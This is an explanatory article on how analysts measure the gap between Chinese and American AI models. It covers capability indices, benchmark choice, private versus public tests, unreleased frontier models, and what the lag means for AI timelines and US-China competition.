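# Chinese AI progress: how it is tracked and what it means for AI timelines and international competition

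## What is being tracked and why it matters

Chinese AI progress means improvement in the artificial intelligence systems that companies in China build, and policy debates almost always compare these systems with the best American ones. Research groups, government agencies, journalists and forecasters try to determine how capable the Chinese systems are, how far behind they are and whether the gap is shrinking. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. This is a journalist's summary, not a measurement, but it helps explain why governments are now concerned with the subject.

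Tracking Chinese AI progress matters partly because that progress could change when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival are called timelines, and they are usually probability distributions over years. Chinese companies could bring the date forward by building transformative AI first, or by publishing methods that everyone else then uses. If they mostly reproduce what American companies have already built, the date depends on the American companies, and Chinese progress barely changes it.

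The other question is whether beliefs about Chinese progress change how the two powers behave, which they can do even when they are inaccurate. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) described two opposite responses as possible in Washington. Officials might loosen controls on American companies to keep them ahead, or hawks might press harder to cripple China's AI sector. Researchers use the term racing dynamics for the process by which each rival speeds up or takes more risk because it fears the other will get there first. If racing dynamics are strong, these beliefs also affect AI timelines, since a leader that fears being overtaken spends more and may reach advanced AI sooner.

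### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some frontier models are not available to the public. Gordon describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as reportedly the most capable model at cyber-related tasks, and Anthropic gave only a small number of enterprises access to it. Comparisons of public models therefore leave out frontier models that companies have chosen not to release publicly.

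A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through its maker's app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Journalists often call open-weight models "open-source", although a company can publish weights without releasing its training data or code.

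A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability. Gordon puts DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion parameters. Its successor, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion and uses only 8 billion at a time to read input and 16 billion to write output. Yet DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash beat the larger V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets analysts compare different models on the same tasks. High scores can be misleading. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that some Chinese models may be like pupils who were taught to the test, with scores that overstate what they have learned.

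Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, run or experiment with AI models. It comes mainly from specialized chips, whose best-known designer is the American company Nvidia.

### The companies and the governments

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also have frontier models. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access by subscription or by the token, which is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes.

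The Chinese field is more crowded. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, by the American research group Epoch AI, covers six of the most notable companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, ByteDance and MiniMax. Epoch AI used job postings because outsiders otherwise depend on the companies' technical papers and news reports, and because a company that needs to hire has to disclose which skills it lacks.

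DeepSeek is the Chinese AI laboratory best known abroad. Lockwood describes it as the research arm of a quantitative trading firm, an unusual parent for one. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (Liu, 2026) reported that the internet company Tencent has since put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round and become its largest outside investor.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion. Gordon lists Alibaba, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan among its backers. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, also competes directly with Moonshot through its Qwen models, which were in development well before DeepSeek became famous. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers use Qwen models all over the world. The Chinese companies therefore compete with one another while sharing investors, and statements about "China's"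 AI capability usually refer to whichever of them most recently released a strong model.

Z.ai, also known by its older name Zhipu, makes the GLM models. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are among the six startups that Chinese media and investors named the "AI tigers"; Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* lists the other three as Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI.

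ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, develops the Doubao language models. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reported the release of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 video model in July 2026.

Chinese AI companies tend to be more open with their models' weights than American ones, but some have changed their approach, in both directions. Baidu, the search company, began with closed models and later published the weights of some of its flagships. Alibaba has gone the other way. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company is withholding the weights of its newest flagship, unlike those of earlier ones.

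The US and Chinese governments both shape what these companies can do. The US government restricts which chips China may buy, and in July 2026 President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, runs the "AI Plus" program to spread AI through the economy. Xinhua's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that the agency announced in November that practical application should drive technical innovation, with mining, work at heights and disaster relief as early priorities. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quotes China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warning that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political system.

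### Chronology

The date of the chip controls comes from The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026), and the dates of DeepSeek's models are from the company's release list for software developers (DeepSeek, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council issues its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan |
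| October 2022 | The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek previews V4 |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3; the weights follow on 27 July |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek releases its latest update of V4.1-Flash |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November 2026 | Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max and Z.ai releases GLM-5.4 |
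| November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Early December 2026 | MiniMax releases M4 |

A developer's "latest flagship" can be hard to identify. DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1-Flash, is the smallest of a new family. The company is phasing out V4-Pro and sends requests for it to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro is ready, so a test of DeepSeek in late 2026 falls between large models.

### Two ways to measure a lag

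"Six months behind" can mean two things. Suppose countries A and B build models and everyone accepts the same test of capability. In January, A's best model scores 124 and B's scores 112. A has been gaining 2 points a month, so it passed 112 the previous July, six months earlier. This is the backward-looking gap, the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability.

But B gains only 1 point a month, so it will need twelve months to climb from 112 to 124. This is the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. One analyst can correctly report that B is six months behind while another, using the same scores on the same day, correctly reports that it is a year behind. If B were gaining 4 points a month instead, the forward-looking gap would be three months, shorter than the backward-looking one.

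Let *L*(*t*) be the leader's best score at time *t* and *F*(*t*) the follower's. The backward-looking gap *b* satisfies *L*(*t* − *b*) = *F*(*t*), and the forward-looking gap *f* satisfies *F*(*t* + *f*) = *L*(*t*). When both sides improve at steady rates, *b* is the difference in scores divided by the leader's rate, and *f* is the same difference divided by the follower's rate. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

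An analyst can calculate the backward-looking gap, *b*, from past scores. Estimating the forward-looking gap, *f*, requires a forecast of the follower's progress, and nobody can check that forecast until the follower reaches the leader's current score. In the example, B reaches 124 the following January, exactly twelve months after A did, so the backward-looking gap on that day equals the forward-looking gap of a year earlier. If A has kept its pace, it is at 148 by then.

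The choice between the two measures matters for policy. A government weighing whether its companies could slow down without losing their lead wants to know how soon the rival would reach today's level, which is the forward-looking gap. It will usually find only backward-looking figures, because those are the ones analysts can calculate. If the follower learns partly from the leader, for instance by training on the outputs of the leader's models, a pause by the leader could slow the follower too. A forecast that extends the follower's past rate would then underestimate how long it will take to catch up.

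### Ahead in what?

Being ahead in AI can mean having the best model, the most compute, the widest adoption or the most effective military use, and a country can lead on one and trail on another. According to Al Jazeera's *China’s DeepSeek unveils latest models a year after upending global tech*, the Stanford AI Index 2026 concluded that Chinese companies had "effectively closed" the performance gap. The index also reported that the United States had more top-tier models and higher-impact patents, while China had more publications.

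The best model is the easiest of these to compare, but it also changes the fastest. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combined benchmark score, placed Kimi K3 third in the world shortly after its release in July. By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. A few weeks later OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. A single day's ranking therefore depends largely on which companies have released models most recently.

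Compute affects a company's next model more than its current one. It limits how large a training run the company can attempt, how many experiments it can try beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave his own M4 model 50 points out of 100 at its launch and blamed limited computing power. He also claimed a 55-fold gain in efficiency over two months. Chinese companies often report both compute shortages and efficiency gains, and it is impossible to tell from a good score today which will matter more in a year. Job advertisements analyzed by Epoch AI suggest that the companies still rely on Nvidia's chips while they explore domestic ones.

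Chinese AI looks strongest in adoption, and lower prices explain much of that. At launch, Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. American companies use Kimi too. The coding startup Cursor used it to help build its own coding agent, and DoorDash uses it for some of its simpler work.

The most quoted figure comes from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites its data for the claim that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year, the largest share of any country. This is good evidence that Chinese companies lead in open weights. But the figure excludes most use of GPT, Claude and Gemini, because closed models cannot be downloaded, and it does not show whether anyone used the models they downloaded.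 To measure AI use as a whole, analysts would need the number of tokens each company's models process or the revenue they bring in.

Military use is the hardest to observe. DW reports a view in Washington that whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily as well as economically, and this view gives model rankings much of their political weight. But a high-ranking model strengthens an army only after the army has built it into its weapons, planning or intelligence work and trained people to rely on it, and armed forces have good reason to keep that work secret. Cyber operations are a partial exception, because a model that can find software flaws for a programmer can also find them for an attacker. Chen, the state security minister, named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make such flaws easier to find and turn into weapons.

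## Capability indices and the number of months behind

To estimate how many months Chinese models are behind American ones, analysts combine a Chinese model's results on many benchmarks into one capability score, then find when an American model first reached that score. Estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months, mainly because analysts choose different benchmarks and weight them differently.

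### From test answers to a score

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the formula for its method, which comes from item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory for exams, to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A pupil who solves questions that most others miss is probably able, and a question that only able pupils solve is probably hard. CAISI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

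Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. If the formula fits, a single number per model is therefore enough to compare them.

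CAISI then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks.

CAISI reports ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, or roughly three times for every 200 points, as CAISI describes it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task 93 percent of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and about 60 percent of the time if V4 solves it 10 percent of the time. Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the factor between 11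 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

The gap looks smaller in ordinary benchmark results. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and V4 scored 46 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were about 4.4 times V4's. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail make the measured difference smaller.

### From a score to months

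To convert points into months, CAISI plots the best American and Chinese models by release date, fits a straight line to each group and compares the lines. It found V4 about eight months behind. A simpler comparison gives a similar gap. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, eight and a half months before the V4 preview. The gap is measured from past releases, so it doesn't show how long DeepSeek will need to reach 1260.

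DeepSeek's own technical report, by contrast, shows V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it three times V4's odds. CAISI's results, in percent, show where the difference arises.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics tests | 96–100 | 92–95 | 96–97 |
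| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 on mathematics and comes close on most of the other well-known tests, but it falls far behind on the last three. The questions in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern for open-weight models in general, which were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. V4 may have trained too much on public questions, or it may be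 worse at unfamiliar and lengthy work. Either way, a buyer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would overestimate how well V4 performs on new tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates another widely used score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines item response theory with Bayesian statistics to produce a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. The ECI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, whereas CAISI uses results on individual tasks. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. High scores on hard benchmarks therefore count for more.

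Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that two models can receive comparable ECI scores without having taken any of the same tests. If model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 3 and 4, the scores of other models that took all four show how hard the tests are relative to one another. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two points fix the scale for all other scores.

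Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The average is close to CAISI's figure of eight months, although the two groups use different benchmarks and formulas.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data to May 2026, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Open-weight and closed models do not correspond exactly to Chinese and American ones, but the best open-weight model in the data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was also the best Chinese one. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. A report by the browser maker Mozilla used data on how long a task AI can complete and estimated that open-weight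 models were 4.4 months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla advocates open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

Points do not convert exactly into months. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be seven months, not four. Part of the discrepancy arises because the best score rises in jumps as new models are released. Gemini 3 Pro scored two points higher than K2.6 later did. If the best score had risen smoothly, it would have passed K2.6's score some weeks before Gemini 3 Pro's release.

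Epoch also revises old scores as it adds results and changes its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new model gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.6 points behind GPT-5.1 in the earlier of the two datasets and 3.3 points behind in the later one. Neither model had changed, but at 14 points a year the 2.3-point difference equals about two months. A reported change of a month or two in the gap may therefore result only from revised scores.

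### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July 2026 over how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag (reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

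The most detailed estimate is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). K3 had no official ECI score at launch, so scaling01 first predicted a score of 158.3 from K3's result on Artificial Analysis's index, which tracks the ECI closely among older models. After Epoch published its first results for K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 directly from those results and Moonshot's own figures.

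K3 scored 155.5, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 5.3 months after the weaker model and 4.4 months after the stronger one. The analyst also fitted a line to each country's leading models, and the lines were 6.1 months apart. The same methods gave much shorter gaps on Artificial Analysis's index, where K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

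| Way of measuring K3's backward-looking gap | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Since the nearest stronger US model | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Since the nearest weaker US model | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months accounts for the spacing of releases but not for error in K3's score, so it is too narrow. The 90 percent interval for that score is 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May figures, the lower end corresponds to GPT-5.2 Pro, released seven months before K3, and the upper end to GPT-5.5, released just under three months before K3. Three to seven months is a fairer summary of the ECI evidence on K3.

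Even so, the choice of index matters more than the choice of method. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. K3 is unusually good at some of this work and took first place in a public vote on front-end coding. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3 therefore ranks closer to the leaders on an index with little mathematics than on one that rewards success on hard mathematics.

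The benchmarks Moonshot chose suited K3 even better. The company published results on 35, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or cyber skills.

The ECI is the better guide to general capability, since nobody sets its weights by hand. But Epoch still chooses the benchmarks, and a single number hides how uneven a model's abilities are. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the score into four abilities to address this. Artificial Analysis's index may well be more useful to a company that wants an assistant for routine programming, and scaling01 accepts that it matches users' experience well. A claim that K3 was "weeks behind" is defensible for routine programming but wrong as a description of general capability.

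### When will a Chinese model match Mythos Preview?

The analyst also estimated a forward-looking gap, using Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations on 7 April 2026 and had published its score only on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The analyst converted Anthropic's score to 161 on Epoch's scale, with a plausible range of 158 to 166.

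The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared. The 90 percent interval runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, but it doesn't account for any uncertainty in the target of 161. K3 was 5.5 points short of the target and launched a little under eight months before the March date, so Chinese developers would need to gain about 8.5 points a year to reach 161 by then. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and its own trend line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026.

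Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, is the obvious model to check against this forecast. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it a score of 55, while Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) reported 57 for K3 in July. The newer score is lower because Artificial Analysis changed its index from nine tests in July to ten by October, not because the model is worse. The two scores are therefore not on the same scale, and the analyst's conversion from July no longer applies.

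EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 on the same index in December, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Those figures conflict with the 55 on Artificial Analysis's own page, which is the more direct source. EconoTimes also cites a newer measure, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model.

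A Chinese model has already caught up with a Mythos model on one skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two performed about equally in three simulated cyberattack environments, and Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview. But the forecast was about general capability as measured by the ECI, and none of these results is an ECI score. As of early December 2026, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted, and its central date is still three months away.

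### Why percentage gaps mislead

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index 2026 found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Closes AI Performance Gap with U.S., Stanford Report Says* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess.

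The 2.7 percent lead was 39 points, on ratings of around 1,450. On such a scale, voters comparing the two models would be expected to prefer the American one about 56 percent of the time, calculated as 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)). In 2023 the lead was more than 300 points, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 85 percent. The Chinese models did catch up a long way on this measure, but "2.7 percent" is a poor way to express the remaining gap.

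Arena's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the win rate would still be 56 percent, but the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000, the lead would grow to about 9 percent. The ECI's zero point is also arbitrary, so a small percentage gap can represent a large difference in capability. K3's preliminary score is 3.4 percent below the estimate for Mythos Preview. GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 22 percent below it, despite the fastest progress in the history of AI during the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview.

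Arena also measures something different from the ECI. Stanford found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch found no Chinese model at the frontier in that period. Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests, most of which are much easier than the hardest benchmark problems, so two models can satisfy them almost equally well and still differ greatly on difficult work.

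Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes the other well-known percentage for the gap between US and Chinese AI. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap on top benchmarks fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 percent by October and links the fall to DeepSeek's release of V4.1-Flash in September.

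On benchmarks that report the share of tasks solved, a score of zero means that no tasks were solved, but a percentage gap can still mislead. Suppose two models improve at the same rate, and the leader's odds of solving a task are always four times the follower's. When the leader solves 80 percent of a benchmark, the follower solves 50 percent, so its score is 37.5 percent lower. When the leader solves 95 percent, the follower solves 83 percent, and its score is 13 percent lower. When the leader reaches 99 percent, the follower is at 96 percent, only 3 percent lower. The gap shrinks because the benchmark has become too easy to tell the two apart, not because the follower has caught up.

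For the same reason, what a 6 percent gap means depends on the leader's score. If the leader solves 80 percent of tasks and the follower solves 6 percent fewer, the leader's odds of solving a task are 1.3 times the follower's. If the leader solves 95 percent, they are 2.3 times the follower's. Some of the fall from 9 to 3 percent is probably real, since several Chinese developers released strong models in those months. But halving the percentage gap does not necessarily halve the difference in capability, and the percentage alone can't be converted into a number of months.

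### A US agency as judge

CAISI is part of the US government, so readers may reasonably ask whether its tests are fair to Chinese models. Two of the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst are CAISI's own, and outsiders cannot repeat PortBench because its tasks are private. CAISI also chose the software models used for long tasks and limited their tokens, and that limit could hurt a model that needs more. It estimated V4's cyber score from only part of the cyber benchmark. Cyber skills make up a fifth of the total, and a different agency might have given that weight to writing or to work in Chinese.

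Several features of the evaluation make deliberate bias unlikely. NIST states that CAISI committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 did well. CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond result to check its setup. It also reported that V4 cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable.

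Other evidence supports this. V4 scored 17 percentage points below Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation produced rather than CAISI. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. This is close to what CAISI found.

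The eight-month figure is therefore credible for V4 in the five domains CAISI chose, but it does not measure later Chinese models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI produced in July with its British counterpart, covers only one domain.

### Trend lines and sudden breaks

A fitted line smooths out irregular release dates, but it can also hide a real change of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier line would soon have been far too low. If K3 was the start of a similar acceleration in China, a line through older Chinese models overstates the current gap and puts the catch-up date too late.

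scaling01 considers this unlikely. The analyst counts one or two breaks in about five years, neither of them due to larger models, and size was K3's most obvious novelty. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also notes that K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. On Artificial Analysis's index, however, K3 was ahead of the trend, with a gap of about 1.5 months where the lines implied 2.9. So the evidence for a break comes from the index on which agent and coding tasks weigh most.

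The trend lines are also sensitive to the choice of models and index. Anthropic's trend is 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview and 18 without it, so one model with an uncertain score accounts for more than a quarter of the slope. The analyst's lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on the ECI. Such contradictory forecasts reflect the choice of index more than what is likely to happen in 2027.

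A trend line also assumes that past conditions will continue. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to the usual measure for this reason in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own computing power, talent and data and a part that comes from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The American contribution would shrink if American companies slowed down or guarded their models better, so a line through past scores cannot show how large the gap would be after a slowdown.

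### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons depend on when companies release their models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release, and the general public never received it. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) notes that the July rankings left Mythos out. If American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between publicly released models is smaller than the true gap.

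Mythos Preview makes no difference to K3's backward-looking gap on the ECI, because weaker American models had already passed K3's score by March, but it matters a great deal on Artificial Analysis's index, where K3 was close to the best public models. Mythos Preview would probably have scored at least as high as K3 on that index, because Fable 5 did and scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview. If so, an American model had reached K3's level by 7 April, and perhaps by 24 February. K3's gap on that index would then be 3.3 to 4.7 months, about two or three times the public figure. The forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview would also grow, from 11 months to more than 12.

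The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* makes a similar correction for Kimi K2.6. Counting Mythos from February widens the gap from under two months, based on public releases, to about six. That figure assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. This is plausible for a company that needs publicity and customers, but outsiders cannot verify it, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A fair comparison would use the dates when each side finished its model, which companies rarely disclose.

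Comparing public models is the right way to judge what customers can buy or what attackers can download. Forecasting transformative AI requires comparing internal models, because developers can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The published gaps are probably too small for that purpose. For K3, the difference could be anywhere from zero to about three months, depending on the index.

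## Tests on unseen tasks and single skills

A capability index cannot show which skills a model lacks, or whether it does worse on questions its makers never saw. The usual way to check the latter is a held-out benchmark, a test whose questions are not public. Chinese models generally trail the leading American models by more on these tests than on public ones. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from preparing for public tests, because the private tests also tend to measure harder skills.

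### Public and private tests

The broadest comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, dates from about May 2026 and covers nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each one. For example, DeepSeek's R1 reached several thresholds on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview reached them on 12 September 2024. About 110 such measurements produced the estimated lags of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models barely changes the results from July 2024 onward.

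The method can give longer delays than the backward-looking gap because a strong new model may pass several rungs at once, and the method also counts the lower ones, which closed models passed long before. In the discussion below the post, one author agreed that a good DeepSeek V4 score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would add delays of about five months for the highest rungs and eight or nine for lower ones. Only the five-month delay measures how long ago closed models were at V4's level.

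Several flaws in the private data also widen the gap. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Testers who keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Developers report many of the public scores themselves, which may make the public gap too small. The private gap is therefore probably less than twice the public one, though only large errors would make it the smaller of the two.

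Private tests also differ from public ones in what they measure. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so it is unclear from the study whether the gap was widest there because the tests were secret or because they tested reasoning. Evaluations from 2025 suggest that the gap depends on the skill tested, even when secrecy plays no part. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. In December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on well-known public tests. K2 Thinking was almost level with GPT-5 on general knowledge (89 percent against 90) and slightly ahead on one set of competition mathematics, but it solved only 40 percent of the security puzzles in Cybench, against 74 percent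 for GPT-5. Moonshot could have trained on those public puzzles, so secrecy cannot explain the weak result.

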